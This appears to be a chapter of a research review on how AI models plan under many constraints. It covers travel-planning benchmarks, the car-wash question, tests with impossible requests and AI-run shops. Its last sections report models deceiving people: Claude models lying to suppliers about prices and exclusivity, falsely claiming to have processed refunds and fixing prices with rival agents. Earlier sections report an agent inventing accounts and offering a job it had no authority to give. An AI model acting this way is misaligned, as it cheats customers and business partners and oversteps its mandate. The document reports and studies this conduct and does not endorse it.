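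GPT-5.2 produced a workable schedule for 32.67% of the tasks when it received the information as text, and for 19.33% when it had to read the same information from pictures of web pages. Five people tried 30 of the tasks and did much better, succeeding 77.86% of the time, though they had postgraduate education and so were not average adults.

Both benchmarks are less forgiving than most real trips, where a tourist in Vienna can usually eat somewhere else or see the palace tomorrow. Wang and colleagues blocked time slots and limited tickets, often until only one valid itinerary remained. Zhang and colleagues adjusted their databases until each task had exactly one best solution. But the human results show that these tight constraints don't fully explain why models struggle with the tasks.

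### Twenty conditions at 95%

Suppose that a plan has to satisfy twenty conditions and that a model satisfies each of them 95% of the time. If the successes are independent, the chance that it satisfies all twenty is

0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36

A model that looks nearly perfect on each condition would then fail almost two plans in three. At 99% accuracy per condition, 82% of its plans would succeed, and it would need about 99.5% for 90% of them to succeed. Small gains in accuracy on each condition can therefore greatly increase the share of correct plans.

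If mistakes are not independent, a model that satisfies each condition 95% of the time could get anywhere from 0 to 95% of its plans entirely right. It gets 95% right if all the mistakes fall in the same 5% of plans, and none right if every plan contains exactly one mistake, spread evenly over the twenty conditions.

If a model's chances of passing DeepPlanning's eight common-sense areas and satisfying the personal wishes were independent, its overall pass rate would be the product of the nine individual rates. Comparing that product with the actual pass rate shows how far the model departs from independence. For GPT-5.2, the product is at most 0.885⁸ × 0.833, or about 31%. Here 0.885 is the average pass rate across the eight areas, and the product would be smaller if their rates varied around that average.

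| Model | Common sense | Personal wishes | Fully correct if independent | Fully correct in the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 88.5% | 83.3% | at most 31% | 35.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 79.3% | 70.9% | at most 11% | 22.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 86.1% | 80.3% | at most 24% | 61.5% |

Opus 4.6 scored lower than GPT-5.2 on both parts but completed far more plans correctly, because its mistakes were concentrated in fewer plans. Its unsuccessful plans earned an average of only 64% of the common-sense marks, against 82% for GPT-5.2's. GPT-5.2 tended to make one or two mistakes in an otherwise decent plan, while Opus 4.6 more often got everything right or went badly wrong. Despite its lower average scores, Opus 4.6 is probably the better choice for a traveller, because it produces more usable plans and its bad ones are easier to notice.

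Mistakes cluster partly because some trips are harder to plan than others and partly because one mistake can cause several more. If a plan lists the train's arrival an hour too early, lunch and the museum visit may both be scheduled before the traveler can get there.

Meeting one condition can also make another harder to meet, as in the three-block puzzle, and correct plans are then rarer than they would be if the conditions were independent. *WorldTravel* offers some evidence of this. Averaged over ten models, the share of workable schedules fell from 36.3% for tasks with six or seven strict constraints to 3.4% for tasks with ten or eleven. If each constraint carried the same independent risk of failure, the second figure would be about 20%.

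Wang and colleagues conclude that models reach a limit at about ten constraints. Their data support a steep decline more clearly than a general limit at ten, since GPT-5.2 still succeeded on 13.5% of tasks with ten or eleven constraints. The number of fixed appointments doesn't explain the decline. GPT-5.2 succeeded on 11 of the 30 tasks with the most appointments, slightly above its overall rate.

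### Finding the conditions and fitting them together

ShellBench's dinner task required models to both find conditions and satisfy them. Wang and colleagues separated the two. For the 30 tasks with the most appointments, they gave models a complete list of entry times, opening hours, visit lengths and travel times. GPT-5.2 succeeded on 11 tasks both with and without the list. For four other models, the number of successes changed by at most three. Reading web pages also causes failures, as the drop to 19.33% shows, but most of the difficulty remained for these models even when they had complete information.

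This result weakens the prediction from the research results. The requests stated every strict condition, and a program could test each one, but most plans still failed. However, the program graded only finished plans. In the Fermat project, agents could check each step in Lean and try again, whereas here the model got no feedback when it booked a morning visit to an exhibition whose tours began at 14:00. Hao and colleagues supplied the missing check by passing the conditions to a formal solver. Shao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) report in *ChinaTravel* that agents combining a language model with formal rules satisfied the constraints about ten times as often as language models alone.

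Zhang and colleagues examined 80 failed travel plans by Claude Opus 4.5. A plan could contain several errors. They counted 101 cases where parts of a plan didn't fit together, such as overlapping activities, and 86 violations of unstated constraints, such as trying to book a flight for four people when only two seats remained. Models found unstated constraints harder to detect than the wishes in the request. Other plans left out a travel time because the agent had never looked it up, or listed a price of ¥150 after the agent had found ¥100.

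An agent could find the number of remaining seats in the database. The car-wash question instead involves a condition that no database contains, and a conspicuous detail in the question distracts from that condition.

Models score much higher when they reason before answering. With reasoning switched off, GPT-5.2 got 0.4% of its travel plans fully correct, compared with 35.0% at the highest setting. Opus 4.5 rose from 6.7% to 22.7%. Looking things up also seems to help, since models that made more tool calls generally scored higher. GPT-5.2 made about 224 calls per trip, far more than the older agents in the October study that acted with little information. A quick reply from a chatbot may therefore be much worse than the plans behind the same model's published score.

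Models also tend to break more constraints when they write a whole plan at once than when they choose one step at a time. Sun and colleagues found that GPT-5 violated a constraint in 16.4% of its complete plans but in only 5.9% of its step-by-step decisions. When they added tools that resembled the useful ones but did not help, accuracy fell more for whole plans (from 77.3% to 55.4%) than for step-by-step decisions (from 85.3% to 78.7%). A language model graded these answers, so the exact figures are less certain than if a program had checked them. The pattern fits everyday errands, where a source such as a cluttered inbox presents many more options than a person needs.

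### Conditions that surface midway

Many conditions become known only after a plan exists. *AdaPlanBench* (Liu, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 307 household tasks. A model might suggest an iron to get the wrinkles out of a suit and learn that there is no iron at home. It might then suggest another hot appliance and learn that the user is worried about high heat. The exchange continues until a plan breaks no condition, the turns run out, or the model goes two turns without encountering a new condition. Other language models judge whether each plan respects the conditions and whether it would work.

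GPT-5 succeeded on 67.75% of the tasks and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 34.53%, again the reverse of their order on the formal puzzles. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached a plan that met every condition in 91% of cases, slightly more often than GPT-5, but many of those plans were not effective enough to pass. The grading somewhat exaggerates the gap in success rates. A plan had to average at least 4 out of 5 on each of four qualities, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's average for effectiveness was 4.06, just above the cut-off, while GPT-5's was 4.57.

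The tasks are also harder than ordinary housework. Liu and colleagues built the conditions from tools that models had suggested, deliberately blocking the obvious solutions. The average task had about 20 restrictions on what was available and 22 personal preferences, far more than a chore involves in most homes, although a model had to deal only with those it ran into. Preferences caused more trouble than missing objects, perhaps because a single preference can exclude many methods. Avoiding high heat, for instance, rules out the iron, the steamer and the hairdryer.

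Models sometimes broke conditions they had already been given. Liu and colleagues tried repeating all the known conditions at every turn. This raised the share of plans that met them, typically by 5 to 15 percentage points, but for three of the four models it raised overall success by less than 3 points. Forgetting was therefore only a small part of the problem. The models had more trouble finding a method that still worked when the usual ones were unavailable.

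Feedback on a plan improved some results and worsened others. When the researchers told models which qualities of a plan were too weak, success rose by around 10 points over several rounds of revision. Over the same rounds, the share of plans that met all the conditions fell by roughly 20 points for two commercial models and 40 points for two open ones. The models fixed the fault they were told about but broke something that had been right. Similarly, a traveller who asks for a cheaper hotel could get a new plan that, without warning, no longer allows for a train connection. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues saw no benefit when a second copy of the model reviewed each action of their older agents, because the reviewer saw only the same history as the agent and could not check the actual state.

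## The car-wash question and other unstated conditions

In February 2026 a Mastodon user named Kévin asked four AI assistants whether he should walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away to get his car washed. All four recommended walking. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be at the car wash to be washed. The post soon reached the technology forum Hacker News, where it drew 943 comments, as Jo (2026) recounts in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*.

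Within days, the software company Opper put the question to 53 models. Each had to choose "walk" or "drive" and give a reason. Wunderlich reports in *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models* that 11 chose driving on a single try. Opper then asked each model ten more times. Only five were right every time: Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite and Grok-4. Another 15 gave mixed answers, including GPT-5, which chose driving seven times out of ten, and 33 never chose driving.

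Opper also had the same question put to 10,000 people, and 71.5% chose driving. Some of the others probably picked an answer without thinking. Still, more than a quarter of the people gave an answer that any adult would supposedly know was wrong, and only seven of the 53 models scored above 71.5%.

Some of the models' written reasons were odd. Perplexity's models Sonar and Sonar Pro chose driving on the first try, arguing that walking burns calories and that producing the food to replace them causes pollution. Sonar gave the same argument in all ten later runs but concluded each time that walking was better. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that an automatic wash might require driving the car in but still recommended walking. Claude Opus 4.5 suggested walking to the car wash and then driving the car through it.

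A model can therefore answer "drive" without taking the car into account, and a list of right and wrong answers can't show when that has happened.

### Changing the distance

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, looked for a way to tell. A language model assigns a probability to every word that could come next. Li and colleagues gave the question to seven models whose inner workings are public, added the word "Final:", and read off the probabilities of "walk" and "drive" as the next word. Their score is

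s = log p(walk) − log p(drive)

A positive s favours walking, a negative s favours driving, and zero is a tie. With s = 2.3, walking is ten times as probable as driving.

They then varied the distance in 14 steps, from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. Driving is right at every distance, because the car has to be at the car wash. For comparison, they used the same distances for a trip to a coffee shop, where it makes sense to walk if the shop is near and drive if it is far. If the need to bring the car determined the answer, the car-wash score would stay below zero and hardly change with distance.

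No model behaved that way. In all seven, the car-wash score fell with distance in much the same way as the coffee-shop score (the correlations ranged from 0.80 to 0.97). It was just lower, by an average of between 2.0 and 10.1 depending on the model. Li and colleagues summarise the pattern as

s(car wash, d) ≈ s(coffee shop, d) + δ

where d is the distance and δ is a roughly constant negative shift, which represents the effect of the unstated condition. Three of the models show how this produces right and wrong answers.

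| Model | s for coffee, 10 m | s for car wash, 10 m | Average shift δ | Shortest tested distance at which it drives to the car wash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | +26.7 | +12.8 | −10.1 | 1 km |
| Qwen3-32B | +8.4 | +4.9 | −2.9 | 2 km |
| GPT-OSS-120B | +0.9 | −2.1 | −2.5 | 10 m |

Qwen3-32B assigns walking about 4,400 times the probability of driving when the destination is a coffee shop 10 metres away. For a car wash at the same distance, the ratio is about 130. The unstated condition that the car must be at the car wash reduces the preference for walking by a factor of 33, but the model still wrongly favours walking.

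GPT-OSS-120B was the only one of the seven models to give driving a higher probability than walking in the original question. The condition shifts its odds toward driving by a factor of about 20, less than it shifts Qwen3-32B's. That is enough because its bias toward walking is slight. Even for coffee 10 metres away, it gives walking only about 2.5 times the probability of driving. Qwen3-4B has by far the largest shift of the three but still gets the answer wrong, because its bias toward walking short distances is so strong.

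GPT-OSS-120B chose driving in only one of its ten runs in Opper's test, which supports this reading. If the model had accounted for the need for the car, its answers should not depend so much on the wording of the question.

The shift is only roughly constant, though. For Qwen3-8B, the gap between the two trips is 8.8 at 10 metres but averages 4.9 over all distances. In some models, then, the condition also seems to weaken the effect of distance, though it doesn't remove it. The correlation doesn't rule this out, because two curves can fall together without falling equally steeply. The models also wrote no reasoning before "Final:", so the scores reflect immediate judgments, and all seven models were well behind the frontier by the time of the study.

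This pattern does not always lead to a wrong answer. Li and colleagues ran a similar test in which the cheaper of two shops could not provide the service the user needed. The condition still only shifted the curve, but far enough that five of six models preferred the more expensive shop at every price difference.

### Taking the condition away

Most commercial models don't provide access to these probabilities, so Li and colleagues also built a test that needs only ordinary answers. CORE-100 contains 100 everyday scenarios, each in two versions that differ by a small edit, which removes an unstated condition. In one scenario, a couch is too heavy to carry, and changing "couch" to "lamp" reverses the sensible choice. The two versions of a scenario differ in length by a quarter of a word on average, so there is little else that could change a model's answer.

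Let p_A be the probability that a model chooses the action the condition calls for, such as driving, when the condition applies. Let p_R be the probability that it chooses the same action after the edit has removed the condition. Selectivity is the difference:

S = p_A − p_R

S is 1 for a model that always responds correctly to the condition and 0 for a model that recommends driving to everyone, although the second model would get full marks on a test made only of car-wash questions.

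Claude Opus 4.6 ranked first of ten models by ordinary accuracy but fourth by selectivity. Its p_A was 1.00, a perfect score on an ordinary test, but its p_R was 0.18, so its selectivity was about 0.82. In 19 of the 100 scenarios, it usually chose the same cautious action in both versions, so its correct answers there are no evidence that it noticed the condition.

| | p_A | p_R | S |
|---|---|---|---|
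| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.876 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.96 | 0.12 | 0.843 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.816 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.610 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.410 |
| Human raters | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.867 |

DeepSeek V4 Pro and Llama 4 Scout were at opposite ends of the range. All ten models applied a condition that wasn't there more often than they missed a real one, so ordinary accuracy overstated how well each of them did.

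Nine of the ten also scored below the human raters, but that comparison is somewhat unfair to the models. Five trained raters judged each version, and Li and colleagues kept a scenario only if at least four of them agreed on the action, which alone guarantees the raters a selectivity of at least 0.6. Other people would probably score lower than the raters' 0.867 on the same scenarios, as the 71.5% in Opper's poll suggests.

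Selectivity also weights both kinds of mistake equally, though in daily life they are rarely equally serious. Driving 50 metres to buy a gift card wastes a little petrol, but arriving at a car wash on foot makes the whole trip useless. For simple advice, Opus 4.6 may be a better choice than DeepSeek R1, which has higher selectivity but sometimes misses a real condition. Imaginary conditions do more damage in a tightly constrained plan, where they can rule out the only option that works.

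### Things that have to be there

CORE-100 has five kinds of conditions. The car-wash question involves a presence condition, which requires an object to be at the destination. The other four kinds fail when the chosen means can't do the job, when something makes the action invalid (such as driving on a flat tyre), when the service isn't available, or when a step or time window is missed.

Presence conditions were the hardest for the ten models to notice, with a p_A of 0.73, compared with 0.92 to 1.00 for the other groups. When asked whether to walk across the street to have new tyres put on a car, the models recommended driving only 46% of the time on average. Results were similar on the Heuristic Override Benchmark (HOB), a larger and looser set of 500 prompts by the same researchers. The 14 models tested on it averaged 61.5% on presence conditions and between 82% and 93% on the others.

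Models varied widely around these averages. On the presence scenarios in CORE-100, GPT-5.4 was right 47% of the time and Llama 4 Scout 28%, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro made no mistakes and two other models reached 96%. With only 16 such scenarios, small gaps between models mean little, but the best models of mid-2026 had clearly stopped missing this kind of condition on short questions, though they still applied conditions that weren't there.

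HOB also supports the idea that a conspicuous detail makes models more likely to miss the unstated condition. In 19 scenarios, it keeps the condition the same and varies the strength of a distracting detail. One version puts the car wash "literally 50 meters from my front door", and another puts it about two miles away. Accuracy averaged 70.0% with the strongest distraction, 76.1% with a medium one and 84.3% with the weakest.

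Experiments by Jo, an independent researcher who develops an interview-coaching app, offer a clue about why presence is hard. Jo had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write down the situation and the task before recommending anything. The model described the task as getting the car to the car wash in all 17 runs that ended in the right answer, and in terms of the person in the three that failed. A plan for the person's journey doesn't have to account for where the car is. These results cover one question and one model, and the wording of the task could reflect the right answer instead of causing it.

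### Models that notice and carry on

Claude Sonnet 4.5's remark about automatic car washes shows that a model can mention the crucial fact and still ignore it. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) studies this kind of failure with SaliTrap, a benchmark of 1,145 requests that nobody could fulfil, each padded with numbers that make it look like an arithmetic problem. In one, the user asks how many trips workers need to move 300 kilograms of sand in an ordinary open funnel and what the trips will cost, though the sand would run out of the bottom. In another, a shopper plans to pay a supermarket with amusement park tokens and asks how much change to expect. A correct reply points out the problem and doesn't produce the plan.

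Claude Opus 4.7 did best of 12 models, avoiding the trap in 54.8% of requests. Eight models stayed below 30%. Models fell into the trap more often when requests contained more numbers.

Those percentages don't show how often models fail in ordinary use. Wu and colleagues tested candidate requests on four strong models, including Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, and selected ones that caused a failure. When a model avoided the trap in a request, they had the request rewritten to hide the trap better. Nearly any system would score poorly on questions chosen this way, and the researchers acknowledge that they designed SaliTrap to expose weaknesses, not to estimate how common they are.

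The kinds of failure are more informative. GLM-5.1, a Chinese model, noticed the problem early and declined in 27.1% of cases. In another 44.0%, it noticed the problem early but did the calculation anyway. It therefore went ahead in about 62% of the cases where it noticed the problem early, compared with about 20% for Claude Opus 4.7. Wu and colleagues report a higher figure for GLM-5.1, 86.2%, but theirs excludes cases where the model noticed the problem and declined.

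The harm depends on what the model does after it notices the problem. A reply that warns about the funnel and then counts the trips still informs the reader, but an agent that notes the problem in its reasoning and then orders the funnels does real harm.

Wu and colleagues argue that the models have the necessary knowledge but fail to apply it. They took cases in which four models had noticed a problem with a request but complied anyway, removed the story and the numbers, and asked only whether the basic action was possible. The models then answered correctly in 90% to 97% of cases. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the retest covered only cases in which the models had already shown that they knew something was wrong.

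Jo's first study comes closer to testing that. With no special instructions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 recommended walking in all 20 runs. Jo then asked how the car would get washed if its owner was walking, and the model corrected itself in 95% of the runs. Jo concedes that the follow-up question gives away most of the answer. But the model evidently had the necessary information about car washes and could draw the right conclusion once prompted to consider the car.

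### Whether a better prompt helps

If models already have the knowledge, telling them to use it might be enough, and SaliTrap's results look encouraging. Wu and colleagues told two models to check first whether the tools, materials and conditions in a request could do the job. GLM-5.1's success rate rose from 25.9% to 57.4%, and DeepSeek V4 Pro's rose from 13.4% to 42.5%. Two other prompts produced smaller gains, of at least 18 points.

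Every request in SaliTrap is impossible, so a prompt that makes a model suspicious of everything can only raise its score. The test cannot measure how often the same prompt would make the model refuse reasonable requests.

Li and colleagues tested prompts on both versions of their scenarios, so their results do measure that harm. They tried telling four models to think step by step, to list the conditions the goal requires, and to break the goal into steps or resources. Of the 12 combinations of model and instruction, the only statistically reliable improvement came from asking DeepSeek R1 to break down the goal, which raised its selectivity by 0.041. Six of the estimated effects were negative.

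A fourth instruction told models to imagine that the most prominent resource or place in the question was unavailable. With this instruction, DeepSeek R1 was about as accurate as before when the condition applied, but it chose the cautious action far more often when the condition didn't apply, and its selectivity fell from 0.84 to about 0.53. A benchmark made only of trick questions would not have shown this decline.

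The two studies disagree partly because the models in SaliTrap had more room to improve. They started at 13% and 26%, while the four in CORE-100 already chose the right action 87% to 100% of the time when a condition applied. But that can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-5.4 was missing about half of the presence conditions, and none of the prompts raised its overall accuracy on real conditions by even half a percentage point.

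The answer format may matter too. CORE-100 required models to put their choice on the first line of the reply, so an instruction to think step by step takes effect only after the model has chosen, unless it reasons privately first. HOB let models answer freely, and there the instruction to list the necessary conditions helped GPT-5.4. The share of questions it answered correctly in all ten tries rose from 71.8% to 82.4% where a condition applied, and from 58.9% to 70.9% where none did. Added caution alone would not improve both scores. For Llama 4 Scout, the same instruction lowered accuracy on questions where a condition applied. Li and colleagues say they can't tell which difference between the two tests explains the conflicting results. HOB also used a language model as grader, which was less reliable on questions without a condition.

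Jo's results also suggest that the order of reasoning and answering matters. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to set out the situation, the task, the action and the result, its success rate on the car-wash question rose from 0% to 85%. Giving it the relevant facts instead, including that the car was parked in the driveway, raised the rate to only 30%.

*Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (Jo, 2026) then tested the same four-part instruction on the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6. With the instruction alone, the model answered correctly in all 100 runs. With the instruction inside the coaching app's full prompt of more than 60 lines, it answered correctly in none of 20 runs with one user profile and in six of 20 with another.

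Jo blames instructions such as "Lead with specifics", which push a model to state its conclusion first. In one separate trial, the model opened its reply with "Short answer: Walk." It then went through the four parts, worked out that the car had to be there, and ended by recommending driving. The explanation is plausible but untested, because Jo never changed the order of reasoning and conclusion while keeping everything else the same. The long prompt also included instructions to play a job candidate and to keep most answers to 30 to 60 words, either of which could have caused the failures. All the runs also used a mode without extended reasoning.

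A prompt that works in a short trial may therefore have no effect in a finished product. The only way to know is to test it in the product, on questions with and without an unstated condition.

Stating the condition outright works much more reliably. When Li and colleagues added a clause saying, for example, that the couch was too heavy to carry, all ten models chose the right action at least 95% of the time. This is of limited use for planning, because a person who remembers to mention a condition doesn't need the model to notice it.

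### Models of late 2026

The original question has become a poor measure of progress, and new ones are needed, because a model that has read about it can answer correctly without being any better at noticing unstated conditions. Walking still received 36 of 49 votes in Opper's *I want to wash my car*, a later poll of 50 models. But in another poll on the site, Sonar Pro chose to take the car and explained that models are known to fail "the AI car wash test" by fixating on distance.

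For a recent engineering study, *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits*, Yang and Wang (2026) asked 12 models in October for calculations about steel beams under load and spinning turbine disks. In half of the main problems, the load or speed was high enough to collapse the beam or burst the disk, so part of the requested answer didn't exist. The request didn't mention this possibility. Models had to label each reply "solved" or "cannot solve".

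Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol rejected all 70 impossible problems and none of the 70 possible ones, which would be a selectivity of 1. GPT-6 Astra missed one. The test is paired, like CORE-100, so a general habit of caution can't explain the result.

Claude Opus 5, an earlier model, rejected only one of 20 impossible beams. It could calculate the collapse load very accurately when asked separately, and in some replies it stated that the load was too high but still labelled the problem "solved". Yang and Wang then gave it 40 new impossible designs, mixed with 40 possible ones, and asked only whether each load or speed was feasible. It got every one right, although it accepted some of the same impossible designs when asked for full answers. This is better evidence than SaliTrap's that a model can make the right judgment in isolation and fail to act on it during a task, because here the model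 could also have wrongly rejected possible designs.

Some newer models no longer fail this way, but others still do. Gemini 4 Argon rejected only three of the 20 impossible beams, mostly because it gave no answer for 15, usually after running out of time. Rewording the instructions about when to decline helped some models on the original beams, but the gains didn't consistently extend to new designs.

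An engineering limit is also easier to determine than most everyday conditions, since a model can calculate it from numbers in the request. In ordinary work, someone has to find the condition first. *FDE-Gym* (Yang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 95 projects that involved improving a simulated company's software. The score runs from 0 for changing nothing to 1 for matching an expert's solution. On the 20 original projects, the three leading models scored between 0.73 and 0.82 when the instructions stated the relevant rules and constraints, and between 0.39 and 0.62 when the models had to discover these themselves.

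This drop exaggerates how badly the models missed the unstated conditions. FDE-Gym deducts points for contacting the company's staff, and the agents had more reason to do that when the instructions left out the rules. The fuller instructions also explained how the result would be scored. Still, finding the conditions didn't guarantee a good result. Claude Opus 5.5, the best scorer, obtained every key fact from the staff in 23 of the 95 projects, but its software achieved at least 80% of the expert's improvement in only ten of those.

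## Running a small shop for months

Running a small shop is a good test of ordinary planning over a long period. Ordering stock, setting prices and answering customers are simple jobs, but a shopkeeper has to keep doing them for months, and a bad decision one week leaves less money for the next. In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests the safety of AI models, had a Claude model run a real shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month.

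### The first trial

Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes a shop run by Claude Sonnet 3.7, nicknamed Claudius. The shop was a small refrigerator with baskets on top and an iPad for payment. Claudius had a starting balance and instructions to make a profit, and it would go bankrupt if the balance fell below zero. It chose the stock, set the prices, looked for suppliers online and talked to its customers, who were Anthropic employees, through Slack, a messaging app. Staff from Andon Labs restocked the fridge for an hourly fee and secretly posed as the wholesaler. The shop's full history was too long for the model to process at once, so Claudius kept notes, including its balance and expected cash flow.

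Claudius lost money, most steeply on metal cubes. One employee asked for a tungsten cube as a joke, and others wanted them too. Claudius quoted prices without checking what the cubes cost, then bought many and sold them at a loss.

Claudius also passed up easy profits. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, it replied that it would keep the request in mind. It charged $3 for Coke Zero next to a staff fridge where the same drink was free, and kept doing so after a customer pointed this out. For a time, it told customers to pay into an account it had made up.

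Customers also talked Claudius into discounts, and it gave some items away, including a tungsten cube. One employee asked why it offered 25% off to Anthropic staff when they made up 99% of its customers. Claudius agreed this was a good point and announced it would abolish discount codes, but within days it was offering them again. Like Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the car wash, it could recognise a mistake once someone pointed it out, but running a shop also requires not repeating the mistake when the next customer asks for a discount.

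The strangest episode began on 31 March, when Claudius invented a conversation with a non-existent Andon Labs employee. It then claimed to have signed a contract in person at the Simpsons' home address, and the next morning it promised to deliver orders wearing a blue blazer and red tie. Anthropic doesn't know what caused this.

Claudius did find suppliers quickly and refuse orders for sensitive items. Its customers were also unusually difficult, since many tried to make it misbehave as soon as they could talk to it. Their behavior excuses some of the discounts, but not the missed Irn-Bru sale, because that customer was offering to overpay.

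### Newer models, tools and procedures

The shop did much better in a second phase, described in Anthropic's follow-up, *Project Vend* (December 2025). Weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared, and the business expanded to New York and London. Anthropic had replaced the model with Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5. Claudius could now see what it had paid for each item, track customers and orders, browse suppliers' websites, set itself reminders and collect payment before placing an order.

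It also had to follow procedures. In the first phase, it had answered requests for new products with a low price and an optimistic delivery date. Its instructions now required it to check both with its research tools before replying. Prices rose and waits grew longer, but the quotes were more realistic. Anthropic counts this among the most effective changes.

Nobody can say how much of the improvement came from the models and how much from the tools and procedures, because Anthropic changed them together and kept adjusting the set-up. Separating them would have required running the old model with the new procedures, or vice versa. The customers changed too, as employees grew tired of asking for discounts. Some of the improvement clearly came from the tools, though, since any model is less likely to sell a cube below cost when it can see what the shop paid for it.

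Giving Claudius a manager helped little. Anthropic added a second agent, called Seymour Cash, which set sales targets and whose approval Claudius needed for financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80% after it arrived, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. Cash refused more than 100 requests for lenient treatment of customers but approved about eight times as many as it refused. It ran on the same underlying model as Claudius and shared many of its weaknesses. A manager built from the same model mostly repeats the agent's judgment instead of adding new information, as a price lookup does.

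The newer models remained gullible. An employee convinced Claudius, without evidence, that staff had elected a colleague named Mihir as chief executive. When someone reported shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire that person as a guard for $10 an hour, although it had no authority to hire anyone and the wage was below California's minimum. Claudius and Cash were also ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions for delivery in January, until someone told them that a 1958 law bans such deals. Most human shopkeepers probably wouldn't have known about the onion law either, but they probably would have noticed that there was no evidence for Mihir's election.

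Anthropic also lent the shop to reporters at the Wall Street Journal, who tried both set-ups. The machine went bankrupt after the reporters manipulated it into giving away its entire stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

### A simulated year

Simulation makes models easier to compare fairly, because each one can run the same business under the same rules. Andon Labs had built such a test, *Vending-Bench*, before Project Vend. In the original version, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3-mini made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs that failed, in some cases because the model misread delivery schedules (Backlund and Petersson, 2025).

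The current version, described in Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, is harder. A model starts with $500 and runs a vending machine for a simulated year. It finds suppliers online, orders by email, moves goods from storage to the machine and pays $2 a day for its location. Sales depend on price, weather, season and day of the week. Suppliers may overcharge, deliver late or go out of business, and unhappy customers can demand refunds. Andon Labs added these complications after running real machines. It had installed seven by August 2025, according to its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025). A run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, and the score is the bank balance at the end of the year.

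Scores have risen quickly. Gemini 3 Pro held the record with $5,478 until Claude Opus 4.6 reached $8,018, according to *Claude Opus 4.6 Reasons More Over Harder Problems*. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra averaged $15,515. The Grok models improved even faster, from $35 for Grok 4.3 to $10,537 for Grok 4.7, according to Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026). The models had the same tools and rules, so most of this gain must come from the models. Andon Labs found that the best models keep using their tools at a steady rate all year and buy at good prices by bargaining persistently or finding better suppliers.

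Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000 in a year, a figure cited in Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*. Astra makes roughly a quarter of that. The estimate is a calculation, and an ordinary person might make far less.

Newer models don't always earn more. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged $9,235, less than its predecessor, Opus 5, and Claude Fable 5.2 ranked only 12th on Vending-Bench 2 in November 2026. Yet Fable did about twice as well on freelance projects as GPT-6 Astra, the Vending-Bench 2 leader. Rankings therefore reverse between freelance work and shopkeeping, as they did between formal puzzles and travel plans.

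Fable 5.2's result may reflect its suspicions more than its business skill. The model knew it was in a test and remembered details of the research paper about the test, according to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese report on Andon Labs' findings. When a supplier went bankrupt, Fable 5.2 thought it was a trap, and it mistook customer complaints for test questions. It placed orders too small for wholesale prices and bargained weakly. Some of the suspicion was justified, since the simulation includes dishonest suppliers, but the caution cost it money.

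### Real shops with AI managers

Andon Labs has since tried larger real businesses. In Stockholm it gave an agent called Mona a lease, a budget and full control of a café. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) describes strong trade but covers only about the first two weeks, when curiosity about the AI manager probably brought in customers.

The company's San Francisco store, Andon Market, opened in April 2026, run by an agent called Luna. Five months later, Slashdot reported that the news site SFGate had visited and found no customers, nothing useful for sale and a business that was losing money fast. Profit may not be the main purpose, since Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human Employee*, sees no clear reason for the store to exist except as marketing for Andon Labs. Still, unlike in the simulation, where customers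 turn up according to a formula, a real shop has to give people a reason to come in.

An agent can write a sensible rule and still fail to apply it weeks later. In August, Luna decided to dismiss an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. It had written the store's policy but had forgotten it and needed a reminder (Stan, 2026, *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*). Luna also runs on Claude models, and its lapse resembles Claudius abandoning its own decision about discounts a year earlier. People at Andon Labs reviewed the dismissal and carried it out (Pandey, 2026, *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store*), so the headlines about an AI firing someone overstate its independence.

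### Lies, refunds and price-fixing

As profits in the simulation rose, Andon Labs began to see deception. Claude Opus 4.6 told a supplier that it was a loyal customer who bought more than 500 units a month exclusively from them, but it was also ordering from competitors. The false claim won it a 40% price cut, according to a summary on the site Claude World. Opus 4.6 also told a customer that it had processed a refund when it hadn't, and in its review of the year it listed avoiding refunds as a successful strategy.

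A model that gives a false price may have misremembered it. Andon Labs therefore counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the model's context, or if the model's reasoning shows that it deliberately made the number up. By this standard, the payment account that Claudius invented was probably an error, while some of Claude Opus 5.5's emails were lies. In one run, Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 per soda, and its supplier had refused its request for a price of $1.00. It then told a competing supplier that it was paying $1.00, and the competitor matched that price.

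Vending-Bench Arena is a version of the test in which several models run vending machines at the same location and can email one another. The business magazine Inc. reports that Opus 4.6 recruited its rivals to fix prices at $2.50 for standard items and $3.00 for water.

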